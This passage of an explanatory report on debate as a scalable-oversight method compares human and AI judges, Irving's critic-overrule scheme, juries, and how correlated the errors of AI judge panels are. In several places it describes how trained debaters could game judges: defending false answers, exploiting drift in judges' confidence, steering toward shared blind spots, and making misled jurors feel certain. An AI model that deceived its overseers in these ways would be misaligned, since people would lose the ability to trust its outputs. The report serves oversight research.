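| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Side favored by final verdicts | Side favored by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a false general belief | 20% | 44% | False | True |
| People with a true general belief | 62% | 70% | True | True |
| Claude Sonnet 4, own beliefs | 85% | 79% | True | False |
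| Gemma, own beliefs | 72% | 48% | False, barely | False |

Scoring the change would remove the reason to defend the false answer when the judges are people who already believe it, but would create a reason to defend it when the judge is Claude Sonnet 4, if the decline is real. The rule therefore suits judges who know little about a question but follow arguments well, and it is harmful with judges who know the subject but are easily confused by debate.

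It also lets debaters exploit chance variation in stated confidence. If a judge's confidence in the popular answer drifts from 95% to 90% without any argument causing it, a debater who chose the unpopular answer gains 5 points. Organizers could measure the average drift with a no-debate comparison group like the one described earlier, and subtract it.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 proposal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* doesn't require anyone to know what the judge believes. It assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, written ε, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. The debate works as follows:

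1. The organizers choose ε and a collection of questions against which to measure it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks the questions on which he will overrule the judge. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the collection.
3. Alice and Bob argue until the claim depends on small questions that the judge can answer.
4. If a question is unmarked, the judge's answer stands. If it is marked, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
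5. Alice wins if the resulting answers support her claim.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and she could win only because the judge is wrong about certain questions. If those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the collection, Bob can mark them all and substitute the right answers, and Alice loses. But Bob may also overrule correct answers, so a true claim can fail too. Irving shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

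Suppose Alice claims that a drug is safe, and any one of five findings would establish it. Each finding depends on a different kind of question, and each kind makes up 1% of the collection. If ε is 3%, Bob can mark three kinds, and Alice wins by arguing from one of the other two findings. If ε is 5%, he can mark all five, and she loses even though the drug is safe. The rule therefore favors claims with several independent lines of support.

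Bob's marking rule has to cover every question that might come up, so he can't write it out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the organizers ask Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer, then reset him so that he can't adapt to what has happened. They also test him on a sample from the collection to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Alice and Bob both continue from the saved copy, so they know which answers Cliff would reject. However, Cliff must work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

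The choice of collection creates a deeper problem. One option is the questions people normally face. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, raised a difficulty using questions about whether a given computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overrule every answer that matters. In the drug example, questions about one drug are far less than 1% of what people normally face, so Bob could mark them all and Alice could never win.

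The other option is to use the questions that debates reach, which the organizers can learn by watching trained debaters. Bob can then overrule only a small share of the answers in those debates. But trained debaters may steer toward the judge's weak spots, so the judge may be wrong about far more than a fraction ε of these questions.

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many important questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that on some questions a larger team with more expertise and time gives better answers, which would allow a rough estimate if the organizers knew the right collection of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method gives as much protection as possible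 while keeping debate useful, but the judge's real error rate may still be higher than ε.

The proposal works best against false beliefs that affect few questions, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed. A general bias is harder to contain. In another forum comment, Irving gives the example of safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work. If that optimism affects every judgment about safety schemes, and all the debates are about safety schemes, the bias isn't limited to a small fraction of questions.

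### Juries

Using several judges also reduces dependence on one person's beliefs. The 2018 proposal suggests a majority vote, possibly with more weight for people who judge well. Organizers could identify good judges with separate tests or by how often they agree with the majority. Measuring agreement fails when most judges make the same mistake, because the judges who make that mistake most consistently then get the most weight.

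Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed human juries as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, he argues that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining their votes can amplify a bias that jurors share.

The formula for the verdict shows both effects. Suppose the evidence favors B, the right answer, by 1.0. In one jury pool, everyone leans toward A by 2.0. In a second pool, half the people lean toward A by 2.0 and half lean toward B by 2.0. The table shows how often a majority of jurors chosen at random from each pool picks B.

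| Jurors | Everyone leans toward A | Half lean each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 18% | 66% |
| 9 | 7% | 76% |

With varied biases, nine jurors do slightly better than a single unbiased judge, who would be right 73% of the time. With a common bias, each added juror makes a wrong verdict more likely. Debaters who choose their answers would also have less reason to try B, since B would beat A only 7% of the time in front of nine jurors.

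With a jury, organizers can also deal with order bias by showing each juror one randomly chosen order, so nobody has to read two debates. If every juror leans by 2.0 toward whichever side comes first, half will lean each way, and the right-hand column applies. Adding jurors doesn't reduce style bias if jargon sways most people, because all the jurors read the same jargon.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury in 2026. They formed the human voting groups from people who had already judged debates, and compared each group's vote before and after the debates. In weighted voting, the votes of more confident people counted for more.

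| Human procedure | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains in both kinds of voting are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but most of the improvement comes from the debate. After debate, individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time, so majority voting added one or two percentage points and weighting votes by confidence added about four. With roughly 72 groups, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Before debate, slightly fewer than half the individuals were right, and the group votes were even less accurate, as expected when voting amplifies a shared error.

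Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. After these debates they were, and 74% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right. But in consultancy, people became more confident without becoming more accurate, so confidence can also come from persuasion. Debaters trained against a weighted jury would gain most from making the jurors they mislead feel certain.

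Carro and colleagues also built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. With majority voting, debate produced no significant gain at either panel size. This is partly because the design gave the false belief a majority of one in half the panels, and a majority vote mostly reproduces the majority's belief. The panels show what happens when most judges share a bias, but not how often AI judges share one without being instructed to.

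When the copies had to reach a consensus, having them discuss the debate first lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a true majority lost right answers. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When the three copies didn't have to agree, copies in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it.

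Mixed panels did benefit from discussion, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each panel had seven judges, each randomly assigned one of five models and given an invented background. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the backgrounds, and the researchers didn't test voting with these panels.

### How many votes a panel of AI models is worth

Using models from different companies may seem a simple way to obtain independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors went together and converted this into a number of independent votes:

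*effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)*

On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding any number of equally correlated models would raise this to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

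Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Even methods that used the correct answers to weight the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Similarly, in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. A likely reason, given in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, is that AI systems have more in common than people do, including training data and methods.

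Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets by Kohli's measure. This seems to favor human juries, but the comparison can't detect the kind of human bias that would harm a jury most, because the answer key was the majority view of humans. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as the right answer.

These tests also used ordinary questions and no debaters. Debaters trained to win over a panel would be rewarded for finding questions that its members get wrong together, so a panel that counts as two votes on ordinary questions may count as even fewer in a debate.
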